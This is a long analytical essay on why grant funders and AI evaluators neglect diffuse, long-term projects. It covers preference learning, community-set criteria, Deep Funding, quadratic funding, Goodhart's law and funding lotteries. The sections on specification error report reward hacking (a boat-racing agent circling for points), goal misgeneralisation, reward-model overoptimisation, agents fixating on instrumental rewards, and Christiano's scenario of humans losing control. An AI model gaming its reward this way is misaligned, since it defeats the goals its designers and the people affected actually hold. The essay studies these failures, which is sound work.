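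On this view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system should try to learn those. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people judge the options by separate standards such as comfort and health, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. The Bradley–Terry model reduces all this to one number for each option. If raters split evenly between the pump and the chaplain, it gives the two projects the same value, whether the raters consider them equally good or think nobody can compare them.

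People's preferences also adapt to what is available, a point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Patients in a hospice that has never had a chaplain may not miss one. A model trained on their comparisons could undervalue a chaplain even if the patients had no bias towards numbers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For a grant evaluator, these might include reporting uncertainty and never treating a missing figure as zero. They accept that learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Such tasks probably include ranking security fixes for one library, but not choosing between the pump and the chaplain.

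Other researchers share some of these doubts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that preference-learning methods assume a single objective whose authority doesn't change over time. That assumption matters for slow projects, because preference comparisons made in 2026 could decide the fate of a project whose main beneficiaries will live in 2046 and may want something else.

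One reply is that a system can treat raters' comparisons as evidence about a standard, not as the target itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF often works this way already, since companies ask raters which answer is more helpful or follows the instructions better. A funder could ask raters which project gives patients more comfort, instead of which one they prefer. It would still have to decide how much weight to give comfort relative to health.

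Defenders of preference learning can also argue that a funder doesn't need a complete theory of value to start. It can compare its options, look for the worst mistakes and keep revising, much as people reform institutions without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would look like. This is a good argument when mistakes become visible. But if the funder rejects the chaplain, the hospice has no record of the comfort patients would have received, so the next raters have no new reason to choose differently.

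## Can a community set criteria that protect such projects?

Before any rater compares the chaplain with the pump, a hospice's patients, nurses and families could tell the funder that comfort matters. Comfort would then be a community-defined criterion, a standard of judgement that comes from the people a funding decision should serve or from their representatives.

A community can protect such projects in several ways. It can choose the criteria, for example by deciding that comfort counts. It can set their weights, for example by deciding how much comfort is worth a given gain in health. It can vote on individual cases, so that patients themselves choose between the chaplain and the pump. It can also elect a panel to make those decisions.

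A new criterion for comfort doesn't help the chaplain if the evaluator then gives the chaplain's work a zero on it. Community members could vote on the case directly without scoring it, but they would have to know what the chaplain does, and a funder with 500 applicants can't ask them to vote on each one.

### Criteria that funders chose alone

In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) examined what funders ask for when communities have little say. They analysed 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements, representing about $410 million, from 23 funders of projects that use AI for social purposes such as public health.

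Many of the documents described success in technical terms. The application guide for Google's AI Impact Challenge, for example, suggested measuring speed, accuracy, cost or scalability. Funders who asked applicants to involve the intended beneficiaries seldom wanted more than consultation, and some wanted it only once a system was ready to deploy. By then the team has usually decided which problem to solve and what would count as success.

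The calls supported projects for a median of 18 months and offered little money to keep a system running afterwards. These terms could discourage slow projects even if no evaluator marks them down, because applicants have a reason to propose something they can finish and measure in 18 months.

Lin and colleagues studied the documents' wording, not the projects' results, and they caution that their sample isn't representative. They also found exceptions. The Lacuna Fund, which funds datasets, asked applicants to ensure that local people would keep maintaining and using the data. After the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, got fewer South African applications than it expected for a prize in mental health research, it held feedback sessions and developed its next call with an African research centre. The new call gave teams more time, put a person with experience of mental health problems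 on the selection panel, and made community engagement worth 10% of an application's score. At that weight, engagement can decide a close contest but can't make up for low scores on everything else.

### A food charity's allocation rule

Communities can also build the scoring rule themselves. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, often choosing whichever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

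The 23 participants were staff, volunteer drivers, food donors and people who worked for the recipient organisations. They built the rule in four steps:

1. The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate where an organisation's clients live, and the weeks since its last donation.
2. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, and a computer fitted a weight for each factor to those choices. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and then kept whichever version better matched their beliefs. Ten of them kept the fitted one.
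3. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. With m organisations, the one in place k of a ranking gets m − k points.
4. A member of staff sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to food donors. Nearly everyone gave the staff the most weight, because the staff know the whole operation.

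The voting rule affects whether projects with diffuse benefits win, since a project that helps everybody a little is seldom anyone's favourite. Suppose that 40 voters rank an app first, a library second and a game third. Another 35 rank the game first, the library second and the app third, and 25 rank the library first, the app second and the game third. If only first choices count, the library comes last. Under a Borda count that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the library wins with 125 points, against 105 for the app and 70 for the game.

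Lee and colleagues tested the finished rule on records of 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
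| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The drop in inequality isn't strong evidence for the participants' criteria, because choosing recipients at random gave an even lower index of 32. The poverty figures are better evidence, since a random choice would only reflect the average organisation. But this was a simulation, so it didn't test whether organisations would accept the food, volunteers would agree to the drives, or anyone would eat better.

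The rule also missed some things participants cared about. The researchers kept only factors that people mentioned often and that had reliable data, so the rule excluded benefits that nobody could measure. One staff member said a computer would never know that somebody at a recipient organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies. A person makes the decision in the last step and can consider that kind of knowledge.

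The researchers' way of asking also affected the answers. One member of staff favoured organisations with poorer clients when she wrote a scoring rule, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model built from her comparisons because she found it more practical. A funder that asks people for principles may therefore get different criteria from one that asks them to judge cases.

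Many charities don't involve the community at this stage. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a similar service for rejected truckloads of food, for which researchers chose the matching algorithm through theory and experiments. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design a rule on its own when it has a legitimate metric, for example if its only goal is to shorten drives.

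### Tracing credit through a network

Nobody knows all the software that a large system relies on, and background projects can run short of money even when many other projects need them. In February 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Funding Coordination* page gave the example of libp2p, code used by several of the main Ethereum programs, whose maintainers had recently warned about funding.

Deep Funding, the scheme in which models extend jurors' comparisons, tries to send money to such projects. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes how it works:

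1. The organisers map which projects depend on which others. The first map had about 40,000 links.
2. Anyone can enter an AI model that gives each link a number, the share of the credit for project A that belongs to project B.
3. Jurors check a random sample of links by saying which of two projects deserves more credit.
4. The organisers divide the money according to the model, or group of models, that best matches the jurors.

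Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, put up $250,000 for the pilot, with $170,000 for projects and $80,000 in prizes for the models.

Jurors can answer "how much of Y is due to X?" more easily than "what is X worth?" because they don't need to put a value on Y. A browser developer can say whether an XML library or an image library matters more to the browser without knowing what browsers are worth to the world. The shares of credit for each product also add up to 100%, so jurors can't credit each of 50 indispensable libraries with the whole browser.

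Multiplying the shares along the links then gives an estimate of indirect value. Suppose a funder has $350,000 and a major project gets 10% of it, or $35,000. If 80% of the credit belongs to the project's own work, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A library with 5% of the dependencies' credit gets $350. If ten such projects each pass on $350, the library gets $3,500, even though each of its benefits was small and those projects' users have never heard of it.

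The method says nothing about how much money software should get compared with hospices. The funder has to settle that before the division starts.

### How well the jurors did

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. When two jurors judged the same pair of core Ethereum projects, which are fairly similar in importance, they picked the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed 89% of the time on those projects' dependencies, which vary more in importance, from critical libraries to minor tools.

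The first rate comes from only 60 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74%. The second comes from only 28, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. As with grant reviewers, agreement doesn't mean the judgments are accurate.

Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jury's software, describes another problem in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors also said how many times more valuable the better project was, and their median answer was 5. But the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. The fitted weights gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, a consequence the juror had no way to see while answering.

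### From a contest to a market

In late 2025, the organisers tested the contest between models alongside a prediction market, using 45 code repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code) and about 700 comparisons. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that they wanted a market because one person could enter many models in the contest and hope that one would do well by chance, and every model had to cover every repository. In a market, traders can limit their bets to the projects they know about.

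A token for a library pays 2 cents if the jury gives the library 2% of the credit. If the token costs 1 cent, a trader who expects that verdict can double her money by buying, and her purchase pushes the price up. The organisers then divide the funding among the libraries in proportion to their token prices.

The market may average out random disagreement among jurors, but it doesn't remove biases that traders can predict. Yeung and colleagues show that a fully informed trader would push the price to

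price = true share + jurors' expected bias

They suggest keeping the jurors' identities secret so that traders can't learn their biases. But if nearly all Ethereum developers undervalue a kind of work, a trader can bet on that without knowing who is on the jury.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* is an update from the operators of the first round to use this design, which has a budget of $350,000 and covers 98 repositories. In the trial, five of the ten model builders who got a trading subsidy made a profit and three made a small loss. This suggests that some of them could predict the jury, but it doesn't show whether the jury was right. For the new round, the operators had about 500 evaluations from 50 people, and a committee of three decides which ones count. The operators planned to settle the market and set the payments only after Gitcoin's next grants round.

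Jurors were hard to find. Niemerg launched the new jury app to the public in December 2025, and after about three months roughly 20 people had completed the whole process. Nearly all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions Mehta held with a project's maintainers, either in person or on a call.

To make those sessions manageable, Niemerg had an AI system cut 13,099 project–dependency pairs to 5,314 and suggest a weight for each. Maintainers then corrected perhaps four to seven entries per project. One maintainer argued that a dependency deserved much more weight because of its role in upcoming work, which the AI system had no information about. A record of past use doesn't capture this kind of future value, and the maintainer could add it only because the app let people overrule the suggested weight.

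When jurors leave most of the AI system's suggested weights unchanged, however, their verdict comes partly from the AI system. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread where competitors describe their models, Anas reasoned that most jurors probably change only a few values, and he used the suggested weights as his strongest predictor of the jury's verdict. If other competitors do the same, the contest will reward models for agreeing with the AI system's suggestions.

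### What the map leaves out

Gitcoin acknowledges that a map of code dependencies misses documentation, research, teaching and community work. A commenter on *Deep Funding*, a visual guide to the pilot, said it also misses the companies that run mid-sized groups of servers for the network. Better jurors can't fix these omissions, because jurors are only asked about projects on the map.

Yeung and colleagues allow for unknown dependencies in their general design, so a jury could assign, for example, 10% of the credit to contributors nobody has identified. A funder could hold that share of the money until someone makes a case for it. But Yeung and colleagues also propose funding at most 128 dependencies per project, so any ranked lower would get nothing.

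The operators' entry rules also matter. For the $350,000 round, the winning model from the trial chose 80 of 201 new candidates. The operators then removed repositories that hadn't changed in three months and those labeled as apps in their own descriptions, which left 53. A small, finished library that works well could fail the three-month test because it needs no changes.

New projects do badly on any such map because nothing depends on them yet. The organisers recognised this in *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, which proposed Deep Funding for established repositories and a separate $200,000 for quadratic funding that would also be open to early-stage projects.

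### Letting donations steer the money

In quadratic funding, members of the public give to the projects they like, and the pattern of their gifts determines how a sponsor's larger pool is divided. If person i gives c_i dollars to a project, then before any scaling

funding = (Σ√c_i)²

The formula adds the square roots of all the gifts and squares the total. One hundred gifts of $1 count as 100² = $10,000, while one gift of $100 counts as 10² = $100. When everyone gives the same amount, the result is the number of donors multiplied by the total they gave.

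The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem. If Bob and Sally each give 37.5 towards their radio station, the formula raises their combined 75 to 150, which covers the cost, and the station gets built. If Bob keeps his money, the project gets only Sally's 37.5 and the station isn't built, so he has a reason to pay. Real sponsors have a fixed pool and scale every project's match down to fit it, which weakens this incentive.

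Quadratic funding rewards the number of supporters, so it can help projects with diffuse benefits, but only if the beneficiaries notice them. Suppose 400 users of the app give $1 each, while 40 programmers who know about the library give $10 each. Both projects raise $400. The formula gives the app $160,000 and the library $16,000, so the app gets about $9,100 of a $10,000 matching pool and the library gets about $900. Even people who know they rely on libxml2 may not bother to donate, because each of them gains so little.

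Participation can be low. In one Ethereum round in October 2025, 328 donors gave $6,918 to 23 projects and so directed a pool of $100,000. A project can also cheat by inventing supporters. If one person splits $100 among 100 fake accounts, the project's funding rises from $100 to $10,000 before scaling. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* describes that round's defences, which included identity checks and a $1 minimum gift.

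### People who have no vote

A community's criteria can neglect long-term and diffuse benefits even when everyone who takes part is well informed and sincere, because the people who benefit may not be among them. Food pantry clients had no part in WeBuildAI, and most libxml2 users wouldn't join a quadratic funding round. People not yet born who will depend on the library in 2046 can't take part at all.

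A community can appoint representatives for people it cannot consult directly. Lee and colleagues let staff at recipient organisations speak for their clients, partly because clients seldom know where the food comes from and partly because the food charity had no contact details for them. The staff see those clients regularly and can learn from their complaints. Future users cannot correct a representative who misjudges their needs, so a funder might ask that representative a narrow question, such as which products would fail if nobody maintained a particular software library for twenty years.

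A representative can affect the outcome without a veto. If one holds 20% of the votes in a choice between two projects and backs the library, the library needs only 37.5% of the remaining votes to reach half. The difficult part is deciding on the 20%, because the present voters have to agree to give up some of their influence.

A funder can also include future value in its criteria. Gitcoin's rules for the $350,000 round define a repository's value to Ethereum as "past, present and future". But the market pays traders according to what today's jurors say, so a trader who correctly foresees a library's importance in 2036 earns nothing if the jury overlooks it. The organisers could instead settle some bets on a 2036 jury's verdict. Traders would have to lock up their money for ten years, and the operators already count locked-up money as a cost of the current design.

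### Popularity

Quadratic funding gives projects a reason to campaign, which favours those with a large following and time for publicity. One way to avoid this is a sampled jury, where the funder picks a few dozen people at random and pays them to study the projects. Winning over thousands of supporters then no longer helps much.

Random selection doesn't make the jurors knowledgeable, though. If 2% of the population know what libxml2 does, a random jury of 12 has only a 22% chance of including one of them. Jurors therefore need a briefing, and whoever writes it has a lot of influence. Users of Niemerg's app praised its AI-written summaries more than any other feature. But to stop the summaries from sounding like advertisements, he had told the AI system each project's place in an existing ranking and asked it to match its language to that position. A library ranked too low would get a modest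 description, which could lead jurors to undervalue it too.

Experts know more, but they also have their own favourites. Niemerg recommends requiring each of the 98 repositories to supply at least one evaluator before it can receive money. This would bring in people who understand the code and ease the shortage of jurors. But it would also make the jury a group of grant recipients, with users represented only by the developers who serve them.

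### When criteria become targets

Once a community publishes its criteria, applicants can optimize for them, as with any metric. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which grant proposals that used promotional words such as "innovative" and "unique" were more likely to be funded. In Deep Funding, a developer could add unnecessary links from other projects to her own library.

The models can also reintroduce counts. One competitor in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* proposed to rank repositories by signals such as development activity and influence on the blockchain. If these signals predict most of the jurors' answers, such a model can win and then use the same signals to rank thousands of projects that no juror has seen.

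The operators argue that manipulation should lose money. If a project buys its own tokens until they are overpriced, informed traders can bet against it and profit when the jury reports. This works only if enough people trade. At the time of the operators' update, model builders had placed about $1,500 in trades in a market that would divide $350,000, so a project might gain more in funding than it lost on its bets. Gitcoin lets an evaluator's judgement override the market price when someone suspects manipulation.

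Regular revision makes criteria harder to exploit, because applicants can't be sure which measures will count next time. Optimism changed its rules after each of its voting experiments. But revision takes time, and a community may have little to spare. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the WeBuildAI and MID-Space projects as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. It also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

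Frequent changes to the criteria are also hard on slow projects. A maintainer who plans five years of security work needs some assurance that security will still count when she finishes. A funder could keep the broad criteria fixed for ten years and revise only how juries check them. The maintainer would then know that her work would count, without knowing which measure next year's jury would use.

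## Is the problem a failure to specify the objective?

If a funder has tried some of these remedies and libxml2 still loses to the app, there are four possible causes. The funder may not have decided what it values. It may have decided but left something out of the objective. The objective may be complete but the data poor. Or the trained evaluator may not follow the objective it was given. Only the second, leaving something out of the objective, is a specification error in the narrow sense.

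### One library, four faults

In the inverse reward design example, the app has 5 units of users and no dependent products, while the library has 1 unit of users and 5 of dependent products. If each unit is worth 1, the library should win 6 to 5.

The funder may be unsure how much dependent products matter. If it gives them a weight of w, the library scores 1 + 5w and beats the app when w is above 0.8. Better data won't help a funder choose between a weight of 0.5 and a weight of 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys open problems in the theory of AI agents, lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems in giving a system values.

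Now suppose the funder has settled on a weight of 1, but its formula counts only users. The app wins 5 to 1. The Department of Veterans Affairs tool had this kind of fault, because its instructions treated distance from the patient as a reason to cancel.

If the formula does include dependent products, the funder still has to find them. If the funder's map shows only 2 of the library's 5 units, the library scores 3 and loses. It wins only if the map shows more than four-fifths of those units. The evaluator often misses slow benefits too, because the objective requires a figure for 2036 and the evaluator has only a forecast.

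Finally, the trained evaluator may put the app first even when the objective and the data are both right and a calculation by hand favours the library 6 to 5. This could happen if every project with many dependent products in its training examples also had many users. A model could match all the examples by using the number of users alone, but it would then undervalue a library with many dependent products and few users. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The Veterans Affairs model also departed from its instructions by flagging audit contracts that were listed as exceptions, though probably for simpler reasons.

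| Where the value gets lost | How a funder could check | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder hasn't decided | Describe both projects fully and ask which is better | Discussion, or criteria from the community |
| The objective omits it | Apply the objective by hand to perfect data | A new term |
| The data miss it | Audit the records for a few projects | Better records, surrogates or honest ranges |
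| The evaluator departs from the objective | Compare its ranking with a sum done by hand on the same data | Retraining, clearer instructions or a plain formula |

These faults can occur together, which makes them hard to diagnose. If a funder adds the missing term but has the incomplete map, the library will lose by 5 to 3. The funder may then conclude that the term was useless, when it needed better data.

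### What people add to an incomplete instruction

Some researchers define misspecification more broadly. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call a system misaligned whenever the reward it pursues differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Such a gap can arise because designers didn't think of everything, judged the extra work not worthwhile, or wanted a reward that nobody knows how to implement. By this definition, the incomplete map and the missing term are part of the same problem. They argue that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and compare it with the gaps in ordinary contracts.

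Nobody can write a complete contract, which would say what each side owes the other in every possible situation. A buyer might agree to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday without either of them mentioning hurricanes or rot. They don't intend the farmer to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten. Courts and shared customs supply the missing terms.

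Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A person hired on the same terms walks around the vase, because she knows her employer could charge her for breaking it, other people would blame her, and she would feel ashamed.

A human reviewer who has to favour projects with more users could do something similar for the library by noting that browsers would break without it, even though nobody asked her about browsers. A fixed formula can't add that note, but an LLM might, since it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people discuss what matters and why. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before today's LLMs existed, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the implications of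 incomplete contracts for LLMs as underexplored. In the Veterans Affairs case, the model identified a contract as supplying a hospital's internet and flagged it anyway. That isn't encouraging, but it was one older model with hurried instructions.

An evaluator can also go wrong by filling gaps in its objective. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, the right way to treat the vase depends on the circumstances, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients need urgently, or the vase might be sacred. A funder can leave something out on purpose. Optimism opened its 2024 round only to teams with programs on its own network, and an evaluator that rewarded general usefulness to software would have overruled that choice. Reporting an apparent gap and asking about it is probably safer than filling it silently.

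When a contract can't cover everything, another solution from economics is to sell the business to the person whose decisions affect it most, so that she has a reason to care about all the results, including those no contract mentions. For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewards that reflect the wider outcome. In their example, a system that labels photos on a social network could also earn rewards for the size of the network and lose them for bad publicity. A funder could likewise judge its evaluator partly by how often failures occur in the software its community relies on. This might catch omissions that nobody had thought to list, though it would be hard to tell which grant, or missing grant, caused a failure.

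### Neglect, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

These faults can all occur without anyone cheating. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. It learned to circle the same targets, collecting points without finishing. The closest equivalent in a grant round is an app maker buying fake users.

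People often put both problems down to Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide that law into four forms:

| Form | How the metric fails | A possible case in grant-making |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect the gap between the metric and the goal | A winning app has many users but does each of them little good |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme scores | The most heavily used app turns out to be addictive |
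| Causal | An action that raises the metric leaves the goal unchanged | A funder pays for advertising, and downloads rise without making the software more useful |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own respond to the metric | An app maker buys fake users |

The library's case is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where several things contribute to the goal but the metric relates to only some of them. If the ignored part varies like random noise, it worsens the regressional form. But libraries tend to have many dependent products and apps tend to have few, so the variation isn't random. Manheim and Garrabrant would then call the problem model insufficiency, a type of extremal failure in which a simplified relationship no longer holds outside the cases it came from.

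The distinction affects the remedy. *Embedded Agency* says the regressional form seems the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", and the shrinkage formula is one way to do that. Shrinkage would pull the app's score towards the average for apps. But it wouldn't raise the library's score unless somebody had told the evaluator to expect libraries to have value that user counts don't reflect.

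Neglect may also not be an example of Goodhart's law at all. Goodhart's 1975 remark, which was about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. User counts were already a poor guide to the value of libraries before any funder adopted them, so funders can neglect valuable libraries without any regularity collapsing. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises a similar doubt about the regressional form and also describes "adversarial" as too broad a category. That category would probably include both a maintainer who honestly switches from security fixes to popular features and someone who buys fake users.

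The harm caused by the gap between a metric and the goal depends partly on how that gap is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if huge discrepancies are common enough relative to huge true values, then among the top scorers, those with higher scores tend to have lower true value. A few projects often have far more users than the rest, so a ranking by number of users may be least reliable at the very top, where the funder picks its winners.

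A trained evaluator can also learn to reward a feature that merely correlates with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no better. An LLM trained on past grants could learn to reward long proposals in the same way, even if its instructions never mention length.

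### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

Besides leaving out things it values, a funder may mistakenly include downloads and citations in the objective, even though it values them only as steps towards dependable software or useful discoveries. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can be disastrous.

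Their example has three states. An agent starts in a common state worth 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, ε. The agent then reaches an instrumental goal, which costs it 1 but lets it move on to a terminal goal worth M. After that it returns to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal and pay 1 every turn. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns on average

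true reward per turn = ε(M − 1) ÷ (1 + 2ε)

With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, this is 0.97. Suppose a designer wants to encourage progress and gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. The terminal goal is still worth 100, but an agent that keeps moving spends nearly all its time in the common state, so it averages only 1.03 per turn. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 5 every turn. An optimiser will therefore stay there, and its true reward will be −1 per turn, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any reward above about 1 for the instrumental goal has the same effect.

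Academic research has some of the same features. A discovery that changes medicine may take ten years of failed attempts, and nobody can repeat it on demand. A citable paper is a step towards such a discovery, and an experienced team can write one every year. If a funder gives a little credit for each year's citations, a team that follows the score may keep writing citable papers and never attempt the discovery. The maintainer of a software library faces a similar choice between adding features every month to attract downloads and spending two years on a redesign that removes a class of security holes.

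Marklund and colleagues say this failure is likely when some states have a high reward but are hard to revisit often, and others have a low reward but good prospects and are easy to revisit. Citations seem to fit both conditions, but the theorem covers only the three-state example. The agent in that example also plans its moves over time, so it resembles the researcher more than an evaluator that scores a list once.

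Value learning can introduce the same confusion. People comparing two options often choose the one with better prospects, but a standard method assumes that they chose the one that was already better. Marklund and colleagues prove that the method can then learn the prospects as if they were the reward. They describe an earlier experiment in which a system learned from human feedback to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to climb a ladder to get a key but stayed on the top rung. Similarly, if a juror prefers a project with many downloads because she expects wide adoption later, an evaluator could learn from her choice that downloads are the goal.

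Ng, Harada and Russell, whose work Marklund and colleagues cite, showed how to avoid this trap by rewarding progress in a way that doesn't change which policies are best. Roughly, the agent earns points for moving closer to the goal and loses the same number for moving away, so it gains nothing by standing still. A funder could borrow the idea by giving credit for reaching 1,000 downloads only once, rather than every year.

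### If every funder follows the same metric

A library that one funder overlooks can apply to another. If ten funders each had an independent 20% chance of supporting it, it would have an 89% chance of getting at least one grant. If all ten used the same evaluator and followed its recommendation, the chance would stay at 20%.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar worry about society as a whole. He argued that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, while they remain much worse at pursuing goals they can't. People may then keep optimising the measurable goals long after those goals no longer match what they want. In a comment under the post, he described this as the part of his argument "where our only problem is specifying goals". Under the division used here, that part includes both goals that designers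 leave out and goals that nobody can measure.

Christiano expected the failure to look undramatic. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by aiming for results that look acceptable on video. When things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and people would need to understand very complicated facts to see the problem. A grant programme could fail in a similar but milder way, since a list of popular, well-run apps doesn't look like a mistake.

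*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers a historical precedent against the essay it critiques. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to solve a large class of optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the computer chose 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several more attempts failed, and Dantzig went back to a common-sense diet. The story offers some reassurance that people will catch obvious errors, but less that they will notice when a ranking leaves out a library few people have heard of.

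Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that a society wouldn't stay partly in control of its AI systems for long. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he expected them to use it to align AI further and to reverse harms such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. If they could no longer reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and his post described what would happen if they didn't. Funders can still reverse the neglect of maintenance, so the more immediate question is whether they would notice it.

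### How complete would an objective have to be?

A funder might hope to prevent all this by writing a much better objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much information an objective needs if a very capable agent is going to pursue it. They consider objectives that are fixed in advance and score only outcomes, whether designers write them by hand or learn them from data. Theorem 1 gives a minimum:

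bits of information about people's wishes ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of an agent that pursues an unrelated objective. If D is 2 bits and p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2 million bits. D is divided by p because any one good outcome may be out of reach, so the designer has to identify a great many alternatives.

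The theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about other outcomes from learning whether one outcome is good. Theorem 2 allows the agent to generalise within groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes the groups are unrelated. Real values have far more structure, so a designer may need to give the agent much less information. The danger also comes from the agent's ability to search a vast range of actions, which an evaluator that ranks 500 proposals doesn't have. The theorem therefore adds little to explaining why libxml2 loses a grant. It would matter more if a funder told an AI agent to increase the use of its network and let the agent invent its own programmes.

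Theorem 3 is more relevant to an ordinary funder. It shows that, under a mild condition, even an objective containing very little information can do better than acting with no information, provided it is well chosen and the agent optimises it only to a limited degree. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. It suggests that an incomplete score can be useful if the funder follows it only partly, though it doesn't specify how strongly to follow a particular score.

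### Reserving money for what the objective misses

In the budget example, giving all 100 to the app lost 29% of the possible good when the library was equally valuable. If the funder keeps the same formula but reserves 30 for the library, the grants of 70 and 30 do √70 + √30 = 13.8 units of good, compared with a best possible 14.1, so the loss falls to about 2%. The reserve helps even though the funder hasn't improved its objective or its data, because the first dollars a project receives do the most good.

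The cost appears when the reserved project is poor:

| Reserved for the library | Loss if it is as good as the app | Loss if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% |
| 30 | 2% | 16% |
| 50 | 0% | 29% |

A reserve of 30 does more good than giving the app everything if the library is worth at least about 30% as much as the app. It also does more good on average if at least three in ten reserved projects are as good as the app and the rest are worthless. With a reserve of 10, the threshold is only 16%. These thresholds depend on the square-root formula. If a maintainer needs 40 to do any useful work, a reserve of 30 achieves nothing.

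Somebody also has to choose which projects get the reserved money. If the funder picks libraries by downloads, it may fund the best-known one instead of the one that most needs a maintainer. Optimism's separate 2025 budget for developer tools, a form of reserved share, shows that a funder can divide a budget this way, but it doesn't show how much good the reserved money did.

A funder can reserve money for libraries only if it knows that its objective undervalues them. A partial lottery can help even when the funder doesn't know what its objective has missed. The funder rejects the clearly weak proposals, may fund the strongest outright, and draws lots among the rest. Suppose it has 20 sound proposals, 16 for apps and 4 for libraries, and can fund five. If it ranks them by number of users, it funds five apps. If it gives three grants to the top-ranked apps and draws lots for the other two,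 there is a 43% chance that at least one library wins. If it draws lots for all five, the chance is 72%, but the funder gives up any information the ranking provides about which apps are best.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer grants by lottery among eligible proposals, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots between proposals that its reviewers couldn't rank one above another. These cases show that public funders can run a lottery, but not that the winners did more diffuse, long-term or hard-to-quantify good than the projects a ranking would have chosen.

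A lottery could produce that evidence, however. Only chance separates the winners from the losers in the draw, so a funder could follow both groups, as in a randomised trial, to see what a grant changed. La Caixa's records of rejected proposals can't show this. With two grants drawn per round, the funder would need many rounds to learn much, and slow projects would need decades of follow-up.

The draw also can't help a project that doesn't qualify for it. If a funder first required a minimum number of blockchain transactions, as in Optimism's proposed formula, and then drew lots, libxml2 would still have no chance.
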